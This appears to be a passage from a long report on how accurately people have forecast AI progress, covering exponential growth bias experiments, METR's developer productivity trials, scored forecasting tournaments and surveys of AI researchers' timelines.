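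Help with the arithmetic can also reduce the error. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) found in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* that people saw the growth of the coronavirus as roughly linear and so underestimated it. The researchers then had some participants work through the growth in stages instead of jumping to the final number. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, which repeated the experiment with students, reports that in the original study this aid reduced the error and increased support for social distancing.

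The way a question states the growth rate also matters. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (2020), participants had to estimate when a country with 974 infected people would reach a million. Some read that infections grew by 9% a day, and others that they doubled every eight days, which is almost the same rate. The doubling time makes the problem much easier. Ten doublings multiply 974 by 1,024, so the country reaches a million in about 80 days. Someone who mistakenly added 9% of the original number each day would get 31 years.

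Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, found a much smaller bias when they gave people doubling times instead of growth rates. They also asked how much difference it would make if a high growth rate fell to a low one. The participants were highly educated and knew about exponential growth bias, but they vastly underestimated the difference, by even more than their other answers would suggest. AI forecasters could make the same mistake when judging what it means if a doubling time shortens from seven months to four.

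In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, an experiment that rewarded good answers, participants also strongly overestimated their own accuracy. The researchers point out that a pocket calculator can fix faulty arithmetic but not a misunderstanding of how growth works.

### From a printed series to a forecast of AI

The experimenters told their subjects to assume growth would continue unhindered. People forecasting AI progress have no such guarantee, so a low forecast may reflect a reasonable belief that progress will slow.

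The subjects also had to rely on intuition, and in the Dutch experiments they had only 20 or 30 seconds for each problem. A professional forecaster can fit a curve on a computer, which removes the bias from the calculation, but may still reject the result because it looks absurd. Timmers and Wagenaar expected many readers to find 22,026 much harder to believe than 3, although both predictions describe the same rate of change.

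The respondents to the AI Digest survey made much smaller errors than the students. Their median forecast implied that revenue would grow by a factor of 3.4 from the survey's starting figure, but it grew by a factor of about 4.8. In Wagenaar and Sagaria's model, with α at 1, they took 78% of the exponent into account, compared with the students' 20%. Exponential growth bias may have contributed to their low forecast, but a cautious guess about the market would produce the same error.

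### METR's trial of experienced developers

Forecasters also draw on their own experience of AI, which can mislead them in the opposite direction. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, report a randomized trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. The 16 participants were experienced programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects were mature, averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and had high standards for new contributions.

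Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether the developer could use AI on each task. Because the developers defined the tasks before the toss, they could not make AI look more productive by splitting the work into smaller pieces or writing longer code. When they were allowed to use AI, they could choose any tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour, and they recorded their screens and reported the time they spent on each task.

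METR also asked 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning to predict the result. It gave them a detailed description of the trial and offered them money for accurate answers. The table compares the predictions with the result from 246 completed tasks.

| Judgement | Change in time when developers could use AI | Time for a task that takes 60 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economics experts' forecast | −39% | 37 minutes |
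| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 71 minutes |

The confidence interval for the measured effect runs from 2% to 39% more time, so the slowdown could be small. All four average judgements still lie well outside this range. The developers were reasonably good at judging which tasks would take longer, with a correlation of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times, but they misjudged how AI would affect those times.

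The experts had some reason for optimism, because earlier experiments had found speedups of 21% and 56%, though on artificial tasks. In one, developers wrote a basic web server, a kind of program that probably appears many times in a model's training data. METR's developers were working on large projects they already knew well, so AI could help them less. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported having to make major changes to its code. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing or cleaning up its output.

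Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the developers' familiarity with the code and the tools' unreliability. They consider this part of the analysis speculative because the trial was too small to test so many explanations properly. They also had early evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often write the core of a solution but left out documentation or tests. A benchmark that checks only whether code works would miss these omissions. In a later study described in METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that recent AI agents wrote and that passed the SWE-bench Verified tests.

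It is less clear why the developers still believed afterwards that AI had saved them time. Each developer did each task only once, either with or without AI, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way. Some said working with AI took less effort, which they may have mistaken for taking less time.

The trial shows how wrong such beliefs can be, but the slowdown it measured applies to a narrow group. Becker and colleagues say that AI could still greatly speed up work on a small new project or on unfamiliar code, and that better models might soon speed up the same developers.

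### The attempt to repeat the trial

By early 2026 METR thought this had probably happened, but it could no longer measure the effect reliably. METR (2026) reported on a larger trial, begun in August 2025, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 code repositories.

| Group | Estimated change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
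| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero. METR also believes the estimates understate how much AI helped, because the people and tasks that would have shown the largest gains were often missing. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept this condition. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 hours by hand.

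Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI saves 5% of the time on 70 of them and 60% on the other 30. The true average saving is 21.5%, but if she keeps those 30 tasks out of the trial, the measured saving will be only 5%.

Other problems arose during the work. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they could not use AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned without AI. Others ran an AI agent on one task while working on another, so they struggled to say how long each had taken.

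METR called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change since early 2025. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) is firmer about the direction of the change, stating that the data suggest a material speedup from recent models. This conclusion rests partly on conversations with participants, which is a weakness because the first group judged their own speed so badly. But the selection problem supports the conclusion, since programmers who turn down paid work to keep using a tool probably get something valuable from it, even if that is not always speed.

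The developers' expectations may also have become more informative. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an independent reanalysis, estimated a 6% speedup overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developers seem to have had some idea where AI would help, even if they misjudged how much.

### Self-reported gains in 2026

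METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics, from February to April 2026. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. METR also asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

AI can increase the speed of people's work more than its value, because people take on work they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher may use AI to build an interactive display of her data in an hour instead of a week, but if the display hardly matters to the project, the value of her work has barely changed. METR therefore expects claims about speed to overstate the benefit.

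METR is also cautious about the claims of added value. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. They knew about the earlier trial, and METR leans weakly towards thinking this made their answers more accurate. But they may have overcorrected, or AI may be less useful for their work. Since METR did not randomly choose who learned of the trial's results, the comparison cannot show whether such evidence improves people's judgement.

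Measures of output avoid some of the problems with self-reports but require their own assumptions. Kwa (2026) used the volume of code that Anthropic reported to infer that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of the company's researchers. Others at METR dispute this conclusion.

### Whether the findings conflict

A person can easily underestimate exponential growth and also overestimate a tool's benefit, because these are different judgements. The students in the growth experiments had to project a known process into the future. The developers in METR's study had to compare their work with AI to the same work without it, which they could not observe.

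Respondents to the 2026 survey may have exaggerated AI's current benefit and still underestimated its growth. On one question, the median respondent recalled a gain of 1.3 times in March 2025, reported 2 times for March 2026 and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. These answers imply growth by a factor of about 1.5 in the first year but only 1.25 in the second. If respondents had expected the recalled trend to continue, they would have predicted about 3.1 times, although they may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown.

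The two errors can partly cancel out. Suppose a developer thinks AI makes her 1.25 times as fast when it actually makes her 0.84 times as fast, the average belief and the measured result in METR's first trial. Suppose also that the true figure grows by 50% a year, while she expects 25%. Her forecast for one year ahead is 1.56, and the true figure is 1.26. For two years ahead, the figures are 1.95 and 1.89, so her forecast is nearly right. For three years ahead, her forecast of 2.44 is too low, because the true figure is 2.84.

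## Scored forecasts: what tournaments found when the answers came in

Entrants in forecasting contests can spend days on a question and use any tool they like, whereas the students in the growth experiments had half a minute per problem and could only guess. Many entrants compete for money, and the organisers later score their answers against what happened.

Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned an early AI forecasting contest in 2021 and reported the results in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) and *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament followed in 2022. Its 169 participants were experts in a field such as AI or climate, or superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accuracy on short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172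 questions that have resolved so far. The Institute now also puts questions to a standing panel of experts and superforecasters, and reports the results in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

The table lists these alongside the AI Digest survey. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU of multiple-choice exams, and QuALITY of questions about long texts. For the 2022 tournament's AI questions, the forecast column gives the probability participants assigned to the actual result.

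| Forecasters and date | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's contest, 60–70 people, August–September 2021 | MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| | MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| | Video recognition, June 2022 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| | Recognition of doctored images, June 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| Steinhardt's contest, summer 2022 | MMLU, June 2023 | 72.5% | 86.4% |
| 2022 tournament, 169 people, June–October 2022 | MATH | Superforecasters 9.3%, experts 21.4% | Reached |
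| | MMLU | Superforecasters 7.2%, experts 25% | Reached |
| | QuALITY | Superforecasters 20.1%, experts 43.5% | Reached |
| | Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | Superforecasters 2.3%, experts 8.6% | Reached |
| | Cost of green hydrogen, 2024 | Superforecasters $4.50/kg, experts $3.50/kg | $7.50/kg |
| | CO₂ captured from air, 2024 | Superforecasters 0.32 Mt, experts 0.60 Mt | 0.01 Mt |
| AI Digest survey, 421 people, winter 2024–25 | RE-Bench, end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
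| | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| | OSWorld, end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| | Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| | Revenue of three AI companies, end of 2025 | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Institute's experts, November–December 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | At least 33% |
| Institute's experts, April–May 2026 | Longest 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 8 |

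### A breakthrough on the last day

Steinhardt's forecasters worked through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. They predicted a range of possible scores on each of four tests for June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The best system at the time scored 6.9% on MATH, and the forecasters expected just over 50% by 2025. Steinhardt found this surprisingly bold, but AI passed 50% in 2022.

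The MATH and MMLU results for 2022 both fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. But the size of the MATH error depended heavily on the date of one announcement. Google announced that its Minerva model had scored 50.3% on June 30, the date the forecasts were for. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had waited one more day, the forecast of 12.7% would have been nearly six points too high instead of 38 points too low. The delay would only have postponed the error, since the same forecasters expected just 21% by June 2023.

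Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had not tried hard enough. The prizes averaged about $20 per person per question, and Hypermind's website limited how wide a range people could enter. He had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record and a particular interest in AI, which worked without that limit. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance that the MATH score would be above 50.3% in 2026, but AI reached that score in 2022, so low pay and the website's limit cannot explain the group's error.

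Only the score for recognising images altered to fool the system was lower than forecast. Steinhardt found this worrying because it suggested that AI's capabilities were improving faster than its reliability.

### Better forecasts a year later

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. The best MATH score turned out to be 69.6% and the best MMLU score 86.4%, both near the middle of his forecast ranges (the 41st and 66th percentiles). Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, did slightly better. The Hypermind forecasters did worst, and the MMLU result again fell far outside their range. Their median MMLU forecast was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that combining the strengths of two existing models would already have given 74.2%.

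Participants in the 2022 tournament had predicted scores for 2024, so an early check could judge them only indirectly, by comparing their forecasts with those on Metaculus in August 2023, which drew on a year of extra evidence. A forecaster's 95th percentile is the value they think the score has only a 5% chance of exceeding. Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 50% chance for MMLU. For the AI experts' 95th percentile, the chances were 15% and 30%. Both groups had apparently been too sure that progress would be slow, the superforecasters more so.

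The superforecasters had also been slow to take in news. In the first stage of the tournament, their 95th percentile forecast for MATH in 2024 was 55%, although Minerva reached 50% around the time they were answering. The experts may have looked better partly because they had heard about Minerva. One participant avoided the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's score many months before OpenAI published it.

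Steinhardt had written down his reasons as well as his numbers, so he could check whether he had been right for the right reasons. He had found it easy to imagine a gain of 14 points on MATH, from better ways of choosing among several answers, extra training on mathematics, and better prompts. He counted the actual gain as 18 points and guessed at its sources:

- 8 points from training the model on solutions written out step by step
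- 5 points from a larger model
- 4 points from a better balance between the model's size and its training data
- 2 points from more training data
- a loss of 1 point from less training specifically on mathematics

He had thought of most of these but forgotten that a bigger model would also learn more from data. An improved way of choosing among answers did arrive and added about 10 points, but it broke the contest's rules on training data. His forecast was therefore accurate partly because some mistakes cancelled out. He also acknowledged that two questions are very few to judge anyone on.

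### AI too slow, climate technology too fast

On the 2022 tournament's four AI questions, superforecasters gave the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Both groups were far too optimistic about climate technology, however. Superforecasters predicted 32 times as much carbon capture as happened, and experts predicted 60 times as much. General pessimism about technology therefore doesn't explain why they underestimated AI progress.

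The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters on both AI and climate, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The AI experts may therefore have done better because they were optimistic about technology in general, and AI happened to be advancing quickly. The two results are not enough to tell, because the experts in each field were different people.

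Across the 38 resolved questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of the educated public. But the average individual did not beat a rule that predicts no change or one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median still did not clearly beat the trend rule, and there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule.

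These rules did well in large part because of which questions were asked. Many concerned unlikely events that never happened, or quantities that hardly move in two years. Predicting "no change" works very well for whether a country will use a nuclear weapon this year, but very badly for a MATH score. The result is a reason to doubt forecasters' general skill, but much weaker evidence about their forecasts of AI.

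The Institute also found almost no link between forecasters' accuracy on these questions and their beliefs about the risk of human extinction. A good record on benchmarks therefore does little to show whose estimates of that risk to trust.

### The Olympiad medal

The least expected of the four AI results was the gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest of six problems for school students. In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved the same five problems, just enough for gold. But Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the result revealed little about progress, because the problems were unusual.

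Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, rates the difficulty of Olympiad problems on a scale where 5 is easy and 50 is exceptionally hard. The contest normally has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. In 2025, the five problems the models solved were rated from 5 to 25, and the sixth was rated 50. Only one other year since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or below. Google's Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 a couple of months earlier, and Google's specialised AlphaProof system had solved one rated 40 in 2024.

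Gold would probably have been harder for the models to win in a normal year, with two hard problems, so the forecasters were a little unlucky with the timing. Epoch AI still credited the models with greater reliability, because they wrote five proofs without logical gaps, with only one attempt at each problem.

The argument is convincing about the months before the contest, but it does not excuse the forecasts made in 2022. If earlier systems could already solve problems this hard, forecasters had underestimated AI by more than the medal's date suggests. AI systems could soon solve the hardest problems too. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), several earned full marks at the next Olympiad.

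### Forecasts of things other than test scores

The climate questions raise the possibility that forecasters underestimate progress on benchmarks in particular. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, tested this with questions that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. They covered benchmarks, computing power, the number of research papers, and economic measures such as the value of technology companies. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers.

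Prieto noted the percentile at which each true value fell in the crowd's forecast. These percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100 if the crowd has no bias, and should cluster towards the top if it underestimates progress. Across all the questions he found no evidence of bias, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of papers. Their economic forecasts were slightly too high, by an amount that chance could explain.

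These results fit the idea that AI's test results are more impressive than its effects on the world, but Prieto doubted that some of the other measures had much to do with AI. One group of questions concerned the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Another measure, the number of papers that appear in six months, depends on conference deadlines. Most of the questions came due before or very soon after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

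Forecasters on Metaculus found AI progress hard to predict. The site compares each forecast with a baseline that treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely, and about 30% of the AI forecasts did worse than the baseline. The AI forecasts scored 0.70 on average, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site. Forecasts about two years ahead were at least as accurate as those for less than a year, so distance into the future was not the main problem.

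### Why the 2025 survey did well, and where it failed

Two medians in the AI Digest survey were very accurate, but the one for FrontierMath was partly luck. The AI Futures Project, which helped run the survey, reported in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that 138 people answered before OpenAI announced o3 and 275 answered afterwards. According to Epoch AI, the early group's median was about 30% below the eventual FrontierMath score, and the later group's was about 10% above it. The median for both groups combined was almost exactly right.

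The later group seems to have given too much weight to a single jump, when o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25% within a month or so of the benchmark's release. The analyst who wrote up the survey's results made the same mistake and expected the score to clearly exceed 50% by the end of 2025. The starting value was also too high. It came from OpenAI's own test of o3, but the final result was determined by Epoch AI's tests, which put o3 no higher than 18.7%.

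An outdated starting value affected forecasts for SWE-bench Verified in the opposite direction. The survey first gave the record as 55%, and the organisers raised it to 71.7% several weeks later. Some people reasoned from the lower figure, which should have made their forecasts too low, but the median was still too high. Respondents pointed out that companies were training their models hard for this test, that reasoning models suited it, and that scores usually climb quickly on the steep part of the S-curve. Epoch AI thinks these points were broadly right and cannot fully explain why the score stopped at 80.9%. Together, the models it tested had solved only 87% of the problems.

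For Cybench, many respondents wrote that the tasks were hard, without extrapolating the existing trend. A major update to OSWorld in July 2025 altered most of its tasks, so forecasters had predicted scores on an earlier version of the test. Some forecasts for RE-Bench were impossible because they exceeded 1.82, the average of the maximum possible scores on its seven tasks.

The median revenue forecast was only about half the true figure, for two reasons that contributed about equally. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date, because it relied on OpenAI's revenue in August instead of December 2024. If respondents had expected the same growth from the correct figure of $6.4 billion, they would have predicted about $21.8 billion. The final error was a factor of 1.9, which splits as follows:

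- outdated starting value: 6.4 / 4.7 ≈ 1.36
- growth faster than expected: 30.4 / 21.8 ≈ 1.40

Some respondents may also have confused annualized revenue with the total for the year. Epoch AI doubts this mattered much, since nine of the 33 written explanations clearly referred to annualized revenue and only two to the full-year total.

People who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 did not differ significantly from the rest in how accurately they predicted benchmark results. Someone can expect high benchmark scores and still believe that they are of little use in predicting when AI will be able to do most jobs.

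### Forecasts since late 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel made an error much like the early ones. At the end of 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hardest section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a collection of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, the Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33%, the level forecast for the end of 2030.

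The test was very small, however. A reader of the Institute's report pointed out that the section had only 15 problems, so each is worth nearly seven percentage points. The four best models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. With so few problems, a system whose true success rate is 33% will score below 22% or above 45% about two times in five. The experts still seem to have been too cautious, but one score isn't enough to tell by how much.

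In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long METR's longest 80% time horizon would be by the end of the year. It was 1.5 hours when the survey began on April 20. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, with an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours.

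The experts' forecast implies a doubling time of about seven months, which is METR's long-run average since 2019. A four-month doubling time would have given a forecast of about 6.4 hours, so the panel may have followed the older, slower trend. The question has not resolved, but the public's median is already too low. The best result so far is less than half an hour below the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts, with seven months remaining.

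The AI Digest ran its survey again for 2026 and closed it on January 25, and final scores will be available at the end of the year. The forecaster who writes Planned Obsolescence has scored her own 2026 predictions early. In January, she gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each of five easier tasks during the year, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones.

By August 13, she judged that AI had clearly finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest Olympiad problem, two of the easier tasks. It had probably managed a third, making a simple visual novel. She thought it had met the spirit of one harder task, doing the mathematical work for a paper in a top journal, though it might not explain the work well enough to be published. It was still far from organising a wedding, another of the harder tasks. She concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had expected.

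Her probabilities imply five successes by the end of December. At a steady rate, there would have been about three by mid-August. She counted roughly four, and one borderline case accounts for the difference. She used two AI models to help score the results, and noted that tasks that are easy to specify tend to be easier for AI.

### Biological risk

When a risk forecast depends on whether AI has reached some ability, misjudging that ability also distorts the risk estimate. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

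The experts expected that ability to arrive later than it did. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialties. The virologists were scored individually, and a good team should do better than its average member, so their average is a lower bar than the one in the forecast.

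An expert who thought models were years away from having the ability would have put the risk for the following year near 0.3%. By the expert's own reasoning, the figure should have been up to five times as high once models had the ability. Underestimating what models could already do therefore made the risk forecast too low.

In mid-2025, the research organisation Active Site ran a randomized trial of how access to language models affects people's laboratory work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that superforecasters predicted the outcome more accurately than experts in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a major outbreak in 2028, which suggests that the models had helped less than they expected. Experts can therefore underestimate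 a model's score on a test of laboratory knowledge and still overestimate how much it helps people do laboratory work.

### Who erred least

No group has been the most accurate on every topic. AI experts beat superforecasters on the 2022 benchmark questions, while superforecasters came closer on climate technology and on the laboratory trial. The Forecasting Research Institute has found that when its experts and superforecasters disagree about AI, the experts usually expect more progress. This tendency will make the experts look more accurate whenever AI advances quickly, whether or not they understand it better.

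How people make their forecasts may matter more than their profession. In 2022, Steinhardt thought AI researchers were worse forecasters than professionals, but he based this on casual conversations. When researchers gave formal probabilities in the tournament, with a small reward for accuracy, they did much better. He suggested they had tried harder, although researchers who volunteer for a tournament may also be better forecasters than those who do not.

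The combined forecast of many people is the safest one to rely on. The median answer in the 2022 tournament was much more accurate than a typical individual's, and Metaculus did best in Steinhardt's second comparison. Individual rankings are less useful. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, came third in the AI Digest survey, and the well-known forecaster Peter Wildeford came 14th out of 421, but the survey had only about ten questions, so luck must have strongly affected the order.

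### Whether errors have shrunk

The AI Digest forecasts look much better than those of 2021, but percentage points exaggerate the improvement. The conversion ln(s / (1 − s)) puts scores on a scale that allows for the S-shaped path. It gives these errors for forecasts roughly a year ahead:

| Forecasts for 2022 | Error | Forecasts for 2025 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1.94 too low | Cybench | 1.03 too low |
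| MMLU | 0.45 too low | OSWorld | 0.57 too low |
| Doctored images | 0.18 too high | SWE-bench Verified | 0.55 too high |
| Video recognition | 0.12 too low | FrontierMath | 0.03 too low |
| Average size | 0.67 | Average size | 0.54 |

The average error fell by about a fifth, entirely because of MATH. Without the largest error in each column, the average rose from 0.25 to 0.38. If Google had published Minerva's score a day later, the average for 2022 would have been only about 0.35. The comparison is rough, because the benchmarks also differ in how quickly scores respond to a gain in capability, but it gives no good reason to think that forecasts of test scores have become more accurate.

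Forecasters seem to have become better at judging their own uncertainty. In 2022, two of four results fell outside the 90% ranges of Steinhardt's forecasters. In the AI Digest survey, 80% ranges contained the result about 81% of the time on average across the five benchmarks, though the ranges for revenue were still much too narrow. The two contests had different participants, so the improvement may reflect who took part rather than what forecasters have learned.

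### How much evidence there is for a bias

The table at the start of this section lists 15 resolved forecasts of AI performance on tests and at the Olympiad. Thirteen were too low and two were too high. If the misses were independent and equally likely in either direction, two or fewer would be too high about once in 270 times.

But the misses were not independent, since one advance can raise many scores at once, and MMLU appears three times and MATH twice. When n questions have an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

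n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 15 questions and a correlation of 0.3, this is 2.9. Three fair coins land the same way up one time in four, so on this assumption the count alone is weak evidence. Nobody knows the true correlation, and 0.3 is only an illustration.

The same problem affects the probabilities from the 2022 tournament. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities for the four AI results gives about one in 32,000, but this assumes the results were independent. If faster progress in language models would produce all four, the chance of them all happening could be as high as that of the least likely one, 2.3%. For experts, the two calculations give one in 500 and 8.6%. The superforecasters did badly on either calculation, while the experts could have been moderately unlucky.

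The size of the errors is better evidence than their number. The results for MATH and MMLU fell outside the uncertainty ranges that Steinhardt's forecasters had given. The misses also came from different developments in different years, including Minerva in 2022, GPT-4 in 2023 and reasoning models in 2025. In Prieto's data, forecasters were significantly more pessimistic about benchmarks than about computing power or papers, although his test also treats the questions as independent.

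These results support the claim that forecasters underestimated AI's test scores between 2021 and 2025. They are a much weaker reason to add a fixed correction to the next forecast, since people who know about past errors may already have adjusted. The later FrontierMath respondents apparently adjusted too far after o3. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, and the next large group of questions from the 2022 tournament will not resolve until 2030.

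## Surveys and timeline models: forecasts that keep moving

Forecasts of when AI will be able to do most human work matter more than forecasts of next year's test scores, but hardly any of their predicted dates have arrived. Someone who predicts 2047 may have to wait twenty years to learn whether they were right. Until then, others can judge the forecast only by how it changes and whether its assumptions hold.

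### How a sound forecast moves

A forecaster who knows which way her next revision will go should make it now. If she gives an event a 30% chance today and is sure that she will say 40% next month, she already has reason to say 40%. In general, her probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each one:

p(today) = E[p(later)].

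An unbiased forecaster can expect to change her mind, but the changes she expects in each direction must cancel out when weighted by their probabilities. Suppose she sees a 4% chance that evidence in the next few months will bring her expected date for some milestone forward by 24 months. Her date must then slip by one month if the evidence doesn't appear, because 0.04 × 24 = 0.96 × 1. If she faces the same odds at every review, there is about a two-in-three chance that her date will slip at all of the first ten. Her forecast can therefore move later for years and then jump earlier without being biased.

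The passing of time alone has a similar effect. If a milestone has a constant 6.7% chance of arriving each year, it has an even chance of arriving within ten years. If it hasn't arrived after a year, it still has an even chance of arriving within the next ten, so the even-odds date moves a year later every year until the milestone arrives.

One long run of revisions in the same direction is therefore weak evidence of bias. Even when each revision is equally likely to go either way, six in a row will go the same way one time in 32, and people remember only the runs. Hindsight can also make unbiased forecasts look biased. A calibrated forecaster who starts at 10% will end at 100% one time in ten, and anyone who looks back only at events that happened will see only forecasts that rose.

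The size of the revisions is a better test, if there are enough of them. For a sound forecast that starts at probability p, the squared changes up to the final answer add up to p(1 − p) on average. For a forecast that starts at 20%, this is 0.16. If a forecaster goes from 20% to 60% and back, the squared changes already total 0.32. A sound forecaster may do that once, but one who does it habitually is overreacting to news. Nobody can apply this test properly to long-range AI forecasts, because there are too few of them and they too seldom give probabilities for the same event.

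### Early predictions

The deadlines of a few old forecasts have passed. In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. Both greatly overestimated the pace of progress, whereas forecasters of test scores after 2021 mostly underestimated it.

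In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed a collection of such predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the time of writing. Experts' dates resembled those of non-experts, and dates still in the future resembled those that had already passed. For the reason given above, forecasts can keep putting a milestone twenty years away without being in error, but Simon had named a deadline, not a yearly chance. The collection is also a poor sample of what people believed, because someone who thought human-level AI was centuries away had little reason to publish a date, and nobody would have remembered it if they had.

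### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys avoid some of this selection because everyone answers the same question. The research group AI Impacts surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. Its main question is when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which it calls high-level machine intelligence. Another question is when machines will be able to do the same for every occupation, which it calls full automation of labour.

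| Survey | Even odds of every task | Even odds of every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | |

An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The forecast date for automating every occupation should therefore be no later than the date for every task. In 2023 it was 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to full automation requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both cases. A more likely explanation is that respondents pictured jobs such as surgeon and plumber when asked about occupations, but not when asked about "every task".

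Smaller changes in wording also affect forecasts. AI Impacts asked some respondents for the year by which the chance would reach 50%, and others for the chance by a given year. The two methods should agree, but the answers of people who name a chance tend to imply later dates. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such framing shifts forecasts by ten to fifteen years, about as much as forecasts moved between 2022 and 2023.

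The shift is still informative because AI Impacts compared answers to the same wording. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between those two surveys, so respondents had real news to react to. The date for every task has moved earlier three times in a row, by one year, then thirteen, then five, but three shifts are too few to prove anything about bias. Any single shift is also weak evidence, since the date for occupations moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022 and then 48 years earlier within about a year.

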